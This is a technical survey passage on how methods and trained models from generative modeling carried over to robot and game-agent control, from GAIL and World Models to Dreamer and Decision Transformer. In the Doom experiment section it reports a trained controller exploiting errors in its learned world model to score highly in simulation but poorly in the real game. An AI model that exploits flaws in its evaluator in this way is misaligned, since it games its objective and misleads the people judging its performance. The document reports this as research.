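# Unexpected transfers from generative modeling to the control of robots and other agents

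## How a generative model can choose actions

A generative model produces new data resembling its training data, such as text, pictures or video. Control is the problem of choosing actions step by step toward a goal, with feedback after each step, in a robot, a game or a computer. A robot that makes a bad move has to continue from wherever the move left it, whereas someone who gets a bad picture from an image generator can ask for another. Despite this difference, researchers since about 2014 have repeatedly used methods from text and image generation, and later the trained models themselves, for control. Some of the results surprised the people who produced them. Forecasting what robots and software agents will do therefore requires following progress outside robotics too, and having some idea of how advances in generative modeling carry over to control.

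### The basic pieces

Suppose a collection of examples y₁, …, yₙ comes from some unknown probability distribution. Hoffmann (2026), in *Grounding Diffusion Models with Optimal Control*, describes generative modeling as the task of producing new samples that follow the same distribution. The standard way to train such a model is to adjust its parameters (the numbers inside a neural network) until the sum

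log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)

is as large as possible, which means that the model gives high probability to the examples it has. If seven of ten training photographs show white cups and three show blue ones, a model that fits well will produce a white cup about seven times in ten. Most useful models are conditional: they produce y given some context c, written p(y|c), where c might be a caption.

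Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "the cup is on the", a transformer might assign 60% to "table" and 15% to "shelf". Software generates a whole text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. Tokens can also represent things other than text. For example, an engineer can divide the possible angles of a robot's elbow into numbered steps and use each number as a token.

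In control, the central object is the policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions. For example, a thermostat has a very simple policy of turning on the heat when the temperature is below 19 degrees.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The robot tries something and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for holding the cup and 0 otherwise. Training then shifts the policy toward actions that raise the expected total reward. Trials are easy to run in a video game or a simulator. Zhu points out that on a physical robot they are slow and can break things, and that many situations never recur in quite the same form. Offline reinforcement learning avoids new trials by learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts with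 their rewards.

Behavior cloning doesn't use rewards. A person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to copy the recorded actions. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) calls this the simplest way to use demonstrations, and *LeRobot* (2026), which presents a software library for robot learning, traces it to work by Pomerleau in 1988. In Zhu's notation, training maximizes the sum of log π(a|h,g) over all recorded actions a, where π is the policy, h the history and g the task. This is the formula for training a generative model, with actions in place of pictures. Behavior cloning has therefore always been a form of conditional generative modeling, though the models were rather crude for a long time.

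### Four routes to a cup

A toy task shows what one can do with this overlap. A robot gripper has to cross a table to reach a cup, and a jug stands in between. The gripper can set off 30 degrees to the left, 30 degrees to the right, or straight ahead. On the left there is a cable that often snags the arm. The lab has records of 100 earlier attempts by people of varying skill (the numbers are invented):

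| Direction | Attempts | Reached the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 10 |
| Right | 20 | 16 |
| Straight | 30 | 0 |

The most direct method is to model the action given the observation, p(a|o). This is behavior cloning with a generative model as the policy. A model that fits the records perfectly goes left half the time, right a fifth of the time, and otherwise into the jug. It reaches the cup in 26% of attempts, as often as the people did. A generative policy has one advantage over the older regression policy, because it can keep left and right as separate options. A regression policy outputs a single action and is trained to minimize the squared distance ‖π(o) − a‖² to the recorded one. The average action minimizes this distance, and the average direction in the table is 9 degrees left of center, where the jug is.

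Behavior cloning has other problems even when the model fits the demonstrations perfectly. Small errors move the robot into positions that no demonstrator visited, where its errors grow. Zhu adds that the method has no explicit mechanism for doing better than the demonstrations.

Modeling whole trajectories can let a robot do better than its demonstrators. A trajectory τ is the record of one attempt, (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), and its return R is the total reward, here 1 for reaching the cup and 0 for failing. A model of p(τ|R) trains on both successful and failed attempts. At run time, the operator samples trajectories with R = 1. Of the 26 successes in the table, 16 went right and 10 went left, so the gripper goes right 62% of the time, left 38%, and never straight. Its success rate rises to 57%, which is better than copying the demonstrators but much worse than the 80% it would get by always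 going right.

One could get the same 57% by deleting the failures and cloning the rest. Researchers hope that trajectory models can also combine pieces of different attempts. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Each training path for a simulated robot meets one of two conditions, ending inside a large circle or ending outside a smaller circle within it. When given both conditions at once, the model produces paths that end in the ring between the circles. The paper's system, the Decision Diffuser, uses a diffusion model, a technique from image generation that turns random noise into data through many small corrections. It generates only the sequence of future states, because actions such as joint torques tend to be jerky and hard to model. A separate network then predicts which action leads from each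 state to the next. On standard tests, the system beat existing methods of offline reinforcement learning.

A world model predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action, p(o′|o,a), but does not model which action gets chosen. From the records, it predicts a success rate of 20% for going left, 80% for right and 0% for straight. A planner compares these predictions and picks right, so the robot reaches the cup 80% of the time. For longer tasks, the planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal. It carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. Reinforcement learning can also train a policy inside the world model instead of in the real environment.

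Unlike copying, planning tends to select motions whose outcomes the model predicts too favorably. Nobody in the lab ever reached over the top of the jug, so the model's prediction for that motion is a guess. If the guess is too favorable, a search for the best predicted outcome is more likely to select that motion.

Policies and world models are two parts of one distribution. Zhu writes the joint probability of the next observation and the action in two ways (leaving the task out here for brevity):

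p(o′,a|o) = p(a|o) × p(o′|o,a) = p(o′|o) × p(a|o,o′)

The first product is a policy followed by a world model. The second starts by predicting what comes next, as a video generator does, and then infers the action that would bring it about. In the toy task, the model would first generate a picture of the gripper to the right of the jug, and a second step would infer the motion that gets it there. This order is practical because the predictor can learn from internet video, which is plentiful but rarely comes with a record of motor commands. But a predictor without actions averages over whatever the people in its training videos were doing, and it may generate a future that the robot cannot bring about. Models that learn both the prediction and the action are called world-action models.

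The remaining route is to start any of these methods from a network that has already been trained. The 100 records contain one white cup. If someone asks for the blue mug with the chipped handle, a policy trained only on those records has no similar example to draw on, whereas a vision-language model has been trained on internet pictures and text that include thousands of mugs. Engineers can train such a model further on the robot's records, so that p(a|o) starts from its parameters instead of random ones. Zhu gives RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples of the resulting vision-language-action models. Alternatively, engineers can leave the parameters unchanged, give the model the camera picture and a description of the three directions, and ask it to choose one, which amounts to using p(a|o, prompt). The table gives no success rate for this second approach. The model's earlier training data would favor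 going around a jug, but would contain nothing about this lab's cable.

It makes some sense that training on text helps a model control motion, because text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Zhu observes that a model practices predicting outcomes when it predicts the next token in "she pulled the tablecloth and the jug", and practices choosing actions when the sentence gives the outcome first and the model has to predict the action.

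### Success as an observed event

Conditioning on trajectories with R = 1 produced a better policy from a record of mixed attempts. This technique is much older than the generative models now used for it. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* credits early versions to Cooper and to Shachter, who replaced the reward with a random variable, so that maximizing reward became maximizing the likelihood of a desired observation. The general approach is called control as inference.

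In 2008 Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, connected control to the problem of estimating hidden facts from measurements, such as an aircraft's position from noisy radar. Let v(x) be the cost still to come if one starts in state x and acts optimally. Let r(x) be the probability of the future measurements given x. Todorov proved that for matched pairs of problems

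r(x) ∝ exp(−v(x))

so that a state with low future cost in the control problem is a state with high probability in the estimation problem, and an algorithm for one can solve the other. The proof covers only a subclass of control problems, those in which the controller pays for each departure from what the system would do by itself.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the solution for this class as a distribution over whole trajectories:

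p(τ) = q(τ) × exp(−C(τ)) / Z

Here q is the system's behavior when nobody steers it, C is the cost of a trajectory, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In one of their examples, a tower of four blocks has to move to another position on a ring of four. They fixed the first and last arrangements and computed the probability of every move in between. The first block was equally likely to go left or right, as the symmetry of the ring requires. The most probable plan took the tower apart until each position held one block, then rebuilt it at the goal. Image generators repair damaged pictures in much the same way, by holding the known parts fixed and sampling the rest. Hoffmann lists this as a way to steer a generator of robot plans. The obstacle in 2009 was computation, since an exact solution for four blocks, six positions and 11 time steps already needed about 15 gigabytes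 of memory.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the version that machine learning researchers usually cite. It adds to each time step a yes-or-no variable O, meaning "this step was optimal", with

p(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

where s is the state and r the reward, which must be zero or negative so that the result is a valid probability. One then pretends to have observed O = 1 at every step and asks which actions probably led to that. The answer, p(a|s,O=1), is the policy. For the cup, take O to mean that the gripper reached it. If all three directions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives 20% left and 80% right. If the habits of the 100 earlier attempts set the starting probabilities, it gives the 38% and 62% from before. The gripper still goes left sometimes because sampling from a conditional distribution favors good actions in proportion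 and does not single out the best one. Levine shows that, when actions have certain outcomes, the resulting policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Scaling the rewards up makes the bonus matter less, and in the limit ordinary maximization returns.

Uncertain outcomes cause a worse problem. Suppose a slow grasp always loses 2 points, while a fast grab loses nothing half the time and 10 points the other half, when the cup breaks. On average, the slow grasp loses 2 points and the fast grab loses 5. But the probability of "success" is exp(−2), or about 0.14, for the slow grasp and about 0.50 for the fast grab, so conditioning on success favors the fast grab by nearly four to one. The calculation treats good luck as though the robot could choose it. Levine warns of this risk-seeking behavior and corrects it by preventing the inference from changing how the world responds to actions.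 A trajectory model that only conditions on high return lacks this correction, so it would always choose the fast grab if asked for a return of zero.

### Does a better model of the data mean better control?

If choosing actions amounts to sampling from a conditional distribution, then a better model of that distribution should give better actions, and advances in generating text or images should help people build controllers. Levine made a general form of this argument in 2018, writing that the framework opens control to a wide array of tools for approximate inference. Those tools did prove useful, but the narrower claim that a closer fit to the data brings better control has held up less well.

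Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the likelihood a world model gives to the next step does not always correlate with success at the task. A model can be accurate in most situations but wrong in the few that decide the outcome, for example about the position of a cable. Small errors also compound when a planner feeds the model's predictions back into it to look further ahead. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the relationship between prediction accuracy and task success is not simple, and cites an opposing theoretical result that learning from single steps is optimal in principle.

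Video generators show the same gap between visual quality and usefulness for control. *World-in-World* (2025) tested them as planning aids and found that success depended more on how precisely the video followed the intended actions than on how good it looked. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest for visual quality but had little advantage on robot-specific measures.

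The most careful test of generative policies is *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with regression policies on 28 common behavior-cloning benchmarks, using the same networks for both. The two kinds performed about equally well on most tasks. The generative policies led by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand precision, such as inserting one part into another.

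Pan and colleagues also looked for a situation like the one with the jug, where averaging should cause failure. In Push-T, a task with a T-shaped object, they chose a state where the left and right paths are equally good. All the samples from the generative policy went to the same side, and replacing its samples with their average lowered success only from 97% to 95%. They attribute this to detailed observations and a limited number of demonstrations, which rarely put two conflicting actions in nearly the same situation. They then built a policy that doesn't try to fit a distribution. It predicts an action, then uses that prediction to predict the action again, with some noise added during training. On one set of LIBERO tasks, in which a robot follows written instructions, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, against 81.6% for the full generative policy and 78.0% for the better of two regression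 policies. All of these types of policy had the same error on held-out demonstrations, so that error could not be used to predict which would work better.

These results cover one family of generative policy, mostly on simulated tasks learned one at a time. A robot that learns from many people doing many things may face the jug problem more often, a question Pan and colleagues leave open. Still, much of what control gained from generative modeling seems to have come from things that arrived alongside the density models: larger and better networks, predicting several actions at once (an action chunk), and refining answers over several passes. A forecaster reasoning from the equations in 2018 would have been right that something useful would transfer to control but could easily have been wrong about what. The equations, which had been in print for a decade by then, also don't show when the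 gain would come or how large it would be.

### What crosses over

The routes differ in what the model predicts. For forecasting it also matters what exactly moves from one field to the other.

In a method transfer, researchers borrow a technique and train a new model on control data. The Decision Diffuser, for example, uses diffusion, a technique from image generation, but doesn't build on a trained image generator. In a weight transfer, researchers take a model that has already learned from text, images or video and train it further on control data, as with RT-2. In a direct transfer, a general model controls something with no further training for that purpose, like the model that received a picture of the table and a list of three directions. The same route can involve different kinds of transfer. For example, an engineer can train a world model from scratch on the robot's own records,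 which is a method transfer, or start from a trained video generator, which is a weight transfer.

*The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Moroncelli, Soni and colleagues, 2024), a review of 169 papers, makes a related distinction between pretrained models that researchers use unchanged as tools and generative policies that reinforcement learning trains or refines. Its category of tools is broader than direct transfer because it includes Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes code for reinforcement learning tasks. GPT-4 helps to build the controller in Eureka, but the policy that chooses the actions is produced by reinforcement learning.

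A method transfer requires someone to adapt the technique and collect suitable control data. A weight transfer needs less robot data, but it needs a capable pretrained model that outsiders can train further. A direct transfer needs only a good enough general model, so a single release could change what robots or software agents can do within days. If direct transfers work at all, they should therefore have the shortest lag between an advance in generative modeling and its first competitive result in control.

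### What counts as unexpected

Ajay and colleagues introduce their main result with the words "To our surprise". This is some evidence that the result was unexpected, but they wrote it after seeing the result, and they had thought the idea promising enough to work on for months. Hindsight can also make results seem less surprising than they were, since a reader who knows Todorov's equation can easily feel that everything after it was obvious.

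A fairer test uses records from before the transfer. The paper that introduced the generative method often names its intended uses. Surveys and research agendas from the time show what control researchers were planning. The 2019 review of robot manipulation, for example, lists recent extensions of behavior cloning: combining it with planning through probabilistic inference, adding touch, recovering from errors, and scaling up to tasks like assembling IKEA furniture. None of these extensions comes from generating text or images. Dated forecasts, in which someone put a probability or a year on an outcome, are the best record where they exist. A transfer is unexpected if no one anticipated it in any of these records.

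Whether a transfer was anticipated depends on how specific an anticipation has to be. If "estimation algorithms can solve control problems" is enough, Todorov anticipated nearly all of them in 2008, but if the record must give the architecture, the task and the year, nobody anticipated any. A workable standard is that a record must name both the kind of generative model and a use in control. A sentence proposing image generators as planners for robots meets this standard, while a closing remark that a method "may have many applications" does not. A short paper on image generation has little reason to mention robots, whatever its authors expected. Its omission of them is therefore weaker evidence that a transfer was unexpected than the same omission in a survey of promising directions for robot learning.

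## 2014 to 2020: generative networks in imitation learning and simulated worlds

In the mid-2010s, most researchers who wanted to build agents expected to do so with reinforcement learning in games and simulators. The method had recently produced programs that played Atari games and beat the world champion at Go. Clark (2016), who worked at the research company OpenAI, contrasted this view with the received wisdom that data was the crucial input for AI. In *Issue 19* of a newsletter on AI, he wrote that the field's "new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". In the same years, researchers applied generative networks to control in two smaller lines of work, one on imitation and one on learned simulators.

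### OpenAI's bet on games and web pages

Clark was writing about Universe, software that let a program operate about a thousand games and browser tasks as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), attributed the narrowness of existing agents to their training, in which each one started from scratch and acted at random through tens of millions of trials. It proposed training an agent on many games and websites so that it would reuse what it learned on new ones. The announcement listed computers' learning to generate images, sound and text among the achievements of "Narrow AI", but did not present it as a possible source of the knowledge that agents lacked.

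Universe worked on simple games. An agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. Web pages were harder. OpenAI built 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a given button to answering a message in a simulated email program. Reinforcement learning agents struggled to find any reward on some of these, so the team had to use behavior cloning from human demonstrations.

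If a page has 100 elements and the task requires clicking five of them in the right order, random clicking succeeds once in ten billion attempts, and the agent has nothing to learn from until then. *Learning to Navigate the Web* describes a flight-booking task with about 100 elements and more than 14 million possible instructions, and notes that most attempts at such tasks produce no learning signal. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) turned the browser tasks into a research platform and concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large".

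Andrej Karpathy, who led this web project, called it "way too early" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy said the reward was too sparse and the networks lacked the representations that a language model acquires in pretraining. "You have to get the language model first," Karpathy said. This is hindsight, but the 2016 announcement had already reported the exploration problem. Karpathy also called the field's focus on games "a misstep", and had been suspicious of games at the time, preferring to build agents that could do office work. That choice of task held up well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the computer-use part of OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent, which is built on a language model, had the codename "World of Bits 2".

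OpenAI also stopped working on robots for a while, winding down its first robotics team in 2020. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later said there was little robot data and that other methods offered a more efficient path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities. The company increasingly focused on language models. It may have been betting that they would eventually help with robots, or it may have decided that robots could wait. Zaremba's reasons fit both explanations, so the closure is weak evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI expected the transfers that followed.

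### Imitation as a contest between two networks

Six months earlier, Jonathan Ho, whom OpenAI credits with some of the first results on Universe, had already helped apply generative adversarial networks, or GANs, to control. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into, say, pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real photographs. As training proceeds, the generator's pictures become harder to distinguish from the real ones.

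*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) aimed to imitate an expert from a few demonstrations. Behavior cloning needs a lot of data to keep small errors from compounding. The main alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function that would make the expert's behavior optimal, then runs reinforcement learning to minimize it. This handles whole trajectories, but many versions must solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the cost function. Ho and Ermon questioned the need to recover a cost function when the aim is only to act like the expert.

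Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy encounters each pair of state s and action a. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. What counts as close depends on a penalty placed on the possible cost functions. Without a penalty, the two measures have to match exactly. That is useless with a handful of demonstrations, since the policy could never enter a state missing from the records. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the comparison into the discriminator's job of telling two sources of data apart. The result, called GAIL, looks for a policy π that minimizes, and a discriminator D that maximizes,

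E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here E denotes an average over the pairs that the learner or the expert produces, and D(s,a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the learner. H measures the randomness of the policy, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these records from the expert's.
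3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D(s,a) as the cost of each step.

If the expert always steers the gripper past the jug with 10 centimeters to spare and the learner drifts to within 5, a cloned policy has no data for that position. In GAIL, the discriminator learns to associate the position with the learner, so it receives a low reward, and reinforcement learning then changes the earlier actions that led there.

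Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. The table gives average scores (higher is better) for some of them. Hopper is a one-legged jumper, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Reacher is a simple arm that has to touch a target.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random actions | Behavior cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
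| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL performed much better than behavior cloning on the walking and running tasks. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while behavior cloning remained well below the expert even with 240. Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, behavior cloning did fairly well, but GAIL did worse on average than random actions.

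GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of trial and error. The Hopper policy learned from about 200 recorded steps, but training also took 25 million steps of practice. A physical robot making 20 moves a second would need two weeks without a break to take that many steps, and it would fall repeatedly. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that this was about as much interaction as training the simulated experts from rewards had taken. So GAIL mainly removed the need to write down a reward, which is valuable when nobody knows how to score a task but does little for a lab with one fragile robot arm.

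GAIL's training was also unstable, as it was for GANs in general, because the policy is trained against a cost function that changes whenever the discriminator does. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) still describes GAIL as the best-known work of its kind, with several successors. But *Deep Generative Models in Robotics* (Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) reports that behavior cloning has produced some of the most impressive results, partly because its training is stable and efficient, while inverse reinforcement learning and its variants give more robust policies but have less stable training. In robotics, GANs and the other fast generators of the period were often used for narrower tasks, such as proposing grasps or starting points for a motion planner.

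### The proof that the two fields shared an algorithm

In November 2016, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that some researchers in control had in effect been training GANs already. The proof starts from the best possible discriminator. If p(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under the expert and q(τ) its probability under the learner, the best estimate that τ came from the expert is

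D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

An ordinary GAN has to learn this whole ratio. But the probability of a policy's actions can be computed, so q is known. One standard form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that p equals exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is the expert's unknown cost function and Z is a normalizing constant. This is similar to the distribution Kappen and colleagues used for their tower of blocks. With both substituted into the ratio, the discriminator only has to learn c and Z. Training the discriminator then means inferring the expert's costs, and training the generator against it means reinforcement learning on those costs with a bonus for randomness. This procedure is exactly guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel had developed for control without reference to GANs.

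The paper also explains why one might prefer adversarial training even when direct copying is possible. When a model is too small to represent all of its data, training it to maximize likelihood spreads its probability over every option and the space between them. Adversarial training gives up some variety to stay close to real examples, so with the cup and the jug, the policy would pick one side.

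The proof came five months after GAIL, so it counts as an anticipation only of later work. It qualifies because it specifies both a kind of generative model and a use in control, and Finn and colleagues hoped that researchers would use it to carry ideas between the fields. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) cites another 2016 paper, by Pfau and Vinyals, that connected GANs to reinforcement learning. Anyone following this literature at the end of 2016 had good reason to expect more adversarial methods in control. GAIL appeared about two years after GANs, a short lag, probably because control researchers already had most of the algorithm.

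### Learning inside a model's predictions

Ho and Ermon predicted at the end of their paper that the most data-efficient imitation methods would combine a model of the environment with access to the expert. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) worked on learning such a model, though their agents learned from rewards rather than from an expert. They divided the agent into three networks.

The first is a variational autoencoder, a generative model from 2013. It compresses each frame of a game into a short code, 32 numbers in their racing game, from which a decoder can redraw an approximate frame. The second is a recurrent network, which reads the codes and actions one step at a time and keeps a running summary of them. It outputs a probability distribution over the next code. Earlier networks of this type had generated handwriting and sketches by predicting the next pen stroke. The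 third network, the controller, multiplies the current code z and the summary h by a set of weights to get the action:

a = W[z, h] + b

For the racing game, the controller had 867 parameters, while the other two networks together had about 4.8 million. Ha and Schmidhuber trained those two networks on 10,000 recordings of random driving, without any rewards. An evolutionary algorithm then optimized the controller's parameters by testing different values in the game and building on the best ones.

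The agent scored 906 on average over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 required to solve the game. The best earlier result on the public leaderboard was 838. When the controller received only the code of the current frame, the average fell to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. The predictor therefore helped a lot, even though the controller never used it to plan ahead, because its summary already contained information about what was coming.

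In a second experiment, the controller practiced entirely on the predictor's output, without playing the real game. The task, from the shooter Doom, was to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. A round lasts at most 2,100 time steps, and the task counts as solved if the player survives 750 on average. The predictor again learned from random play, but this time it also learned to predict whether the player was about to die.

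In early runs, the controller exploited the predictor's errors. It found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no move can do in the real game. The predictor had been trained only on random play, so it could be wrong about the unfamiliar moves that the search for high scores turned up. Giving the controller the predictor's internal summary made the problem worse, since this was like letting a player read the game's memory.

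Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the predictions noisier. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into sampling the next code. They trained controllers at several temperatures and then tested each one in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
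| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the predicted monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it learned nothing about dodging and scored slightly worse in the real game than random actions, which score 210. Raising the temperature added noise that made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much noise made the task too hard to learn. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the leaderboard's 820, although its scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556. A high score inside the model did not reliably predict the real score, and finding the best temperature took tests in the real game, so the method still needed some real trials.

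*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the basic design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber that paired a controller with a recurrent model of its world, and concludes that "what is new is the toolkit". By the standard used for GAIL, this transfer was thoroughly anticipated, since Schmidhuber had described both the predictor and its use in control 28 years earlier. But the 1990 paper would not have helped anyone predict when the idea would work on raw images, because that depended on when generative networks became good enough.

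### The Dreamer agents

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach into a series of agents called Dreamer, beginning with a paper in 2020. Dreamer trains the image compressor and the predictor together as one model. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. When the researchers switched off parts of the training signal, they found that Dreamer depended mostly on learning to reconstruct and predict its observations, and less on the rewards.

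The third version still needed up to 100 million steps in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed that need with Dreamer 4, the latest version. Its world model is a transformer that generates frames with a fast method related to diffusion, so it uses newer generative methods than the 2018 system did. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its policy first learned to copy the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the copied behavior.

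Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of hour-long games, but no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, a step on the way to diamonds, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a vision-language-action model that started from Google's Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings. Even plain behavior cloning worked better starting from the world model than from Gemma 3, although Gemma 3's pretraining had used far more data and computing power. In this game at least, learning to predict video was better preparation than learning from internet text and pictures.

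The world model also needed few labeled actions. With keyboard and mouse records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained at least 85% of the benefit of having records for every hour, on two measures of how well its videos matched what happened. This matters for robots because most video lacks motor commands. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects, but they did not report a policy controlling a real robot. Hafner now runs Embo, a company that develops AI for general-purpose robots.

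Errors in the world model remain a problem. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) adds an estimate of how much an agent should trust its own predictions. When the researchers changed two rooms of a maze, this estimate triggered an alarm in both, while standard DreamerV3 gave none. In a test where the agent acted on the estimate, it reached its goal at step 190 instead of step 362.

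## 2019 to 2022: control treated as sequence prediction

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent remembered the past with a recurrent network, the usual choice in 2018 for agents that needed memory. Language researchers were by then switching to transformers, which can access each earlier token directly instead of relying on a running summary. This should help an agent that passed a key a thousand steps ago and has now reached a locked door. But the first attempts to train transformers by reinforcement learning went badly. In 2019 researchers modified the network so that reinforcement learning could train it. From 2021 many of them kept the transformer much as it was and trained it to predict recorded sequences instead of using reinforcement learning.

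### Training transformers by trial and error

Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, compared networks on DMLab-30, a set of 30 simulated 3D tasks on which random actions score 0 and a human scores 100. After 10 billion training steps, a recurrent network averaged 99.3 and a standard transformer 5.0. Mishra and colleagues had reported in 2018 that transformers failed even on simple bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. They suspected that the architecture did not suit sequential information, but this turned out to be wrong.

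Each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to its input and then rescales the sum, a step called normalization. The observation therefore changes at every layer, even before the network has learned anything useful. Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalization so that it affects only what each layer reads. This leaves a path along which the current observation can pass from the first layer to the last unchanged, and it raised the score to 107.0. They then replaced the addition with a gate:

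g(x, y) = (1 − z) × x + z × h

Here x is the input to the layer, y is its output, h is a proposed update that combines the two, and z is a learned value between 0 and 1. Training starts with z set low, so that each layer at first passes its input on almost unchanged.

The resulting network, GTrXL, scored 117.6, with the largest gains on tasks that need memory. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that an agent has to learn simple reactions before memory can help it, and that their changes let it learn those first. Some of the gain may come from size, since GTrXL had seven times as many parameters as the recurrent network. However, a version a third the size of the full GTrXL still scored 111.5.

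GTrXL applied the transformer, an architecture developed for language, to control about two years after it appeared, but did not change the rest of reinforcement learning. A robot making 20 moves a second would need about 16 years of practice to make 10 billion moves.

### Return as an input

Another line of work changed what the network learns. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed to stop predicting rewards and to give the desired reward to the policy as an input. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, then trained agents this way. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the training loss in a simple form:

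‖a − π(s, r)‖²

where π(s, r) is the action that the network outputs in state s when the desired reward is r. After training, the operator sets r to the highest value and uses whatever action comes out.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, explain why this method can use bad data. An attempt that scored 3 out of 10 is still a correct demonstration of how to score 3, so a network that learns which actions go with each score can learn from every recorded attempt. They expected exploration to be the hard part, because the policy improves on its data only by generalizing well or by chance. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve collecting new attempts.

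### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, combined return conditioning with the architecture of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. They write each recorded attempt as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

The states and actions are s and a, and R_t is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from step t to the end of the attempt. If a gripper earns rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 over four steps, its returns-to-go are 2, 2, 1 and 1.

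Decision Transformer turns each return, state and action into one token, which here is a list of numbers instead of a word. The transformer reads the last K steps, usually 30 on Atari games, and learns to predict each action a_t from the tokens up to and including the return R_t and state s_t. For button presses the loss is −log p(a_t | earlier tokens), as in a language model. For continuous motor commands it is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded action, so on robot tasks Decision Transformer is a regression policy with a language model's architecture. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

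To use the model, the operator picks a target return, say 2, and supplies the first state. The model outputs an action, the gripper carries it out, and the software subtracts any reward from the target. If the gripper earns a point on the second step, the target for the third step is 1.

The paper's main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the future reward of each action from the estimated value of the state that follows, and keeps the estimates low for actions missing from the data. For Atari, both methods learned from 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of what another agent had played during its training. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer.

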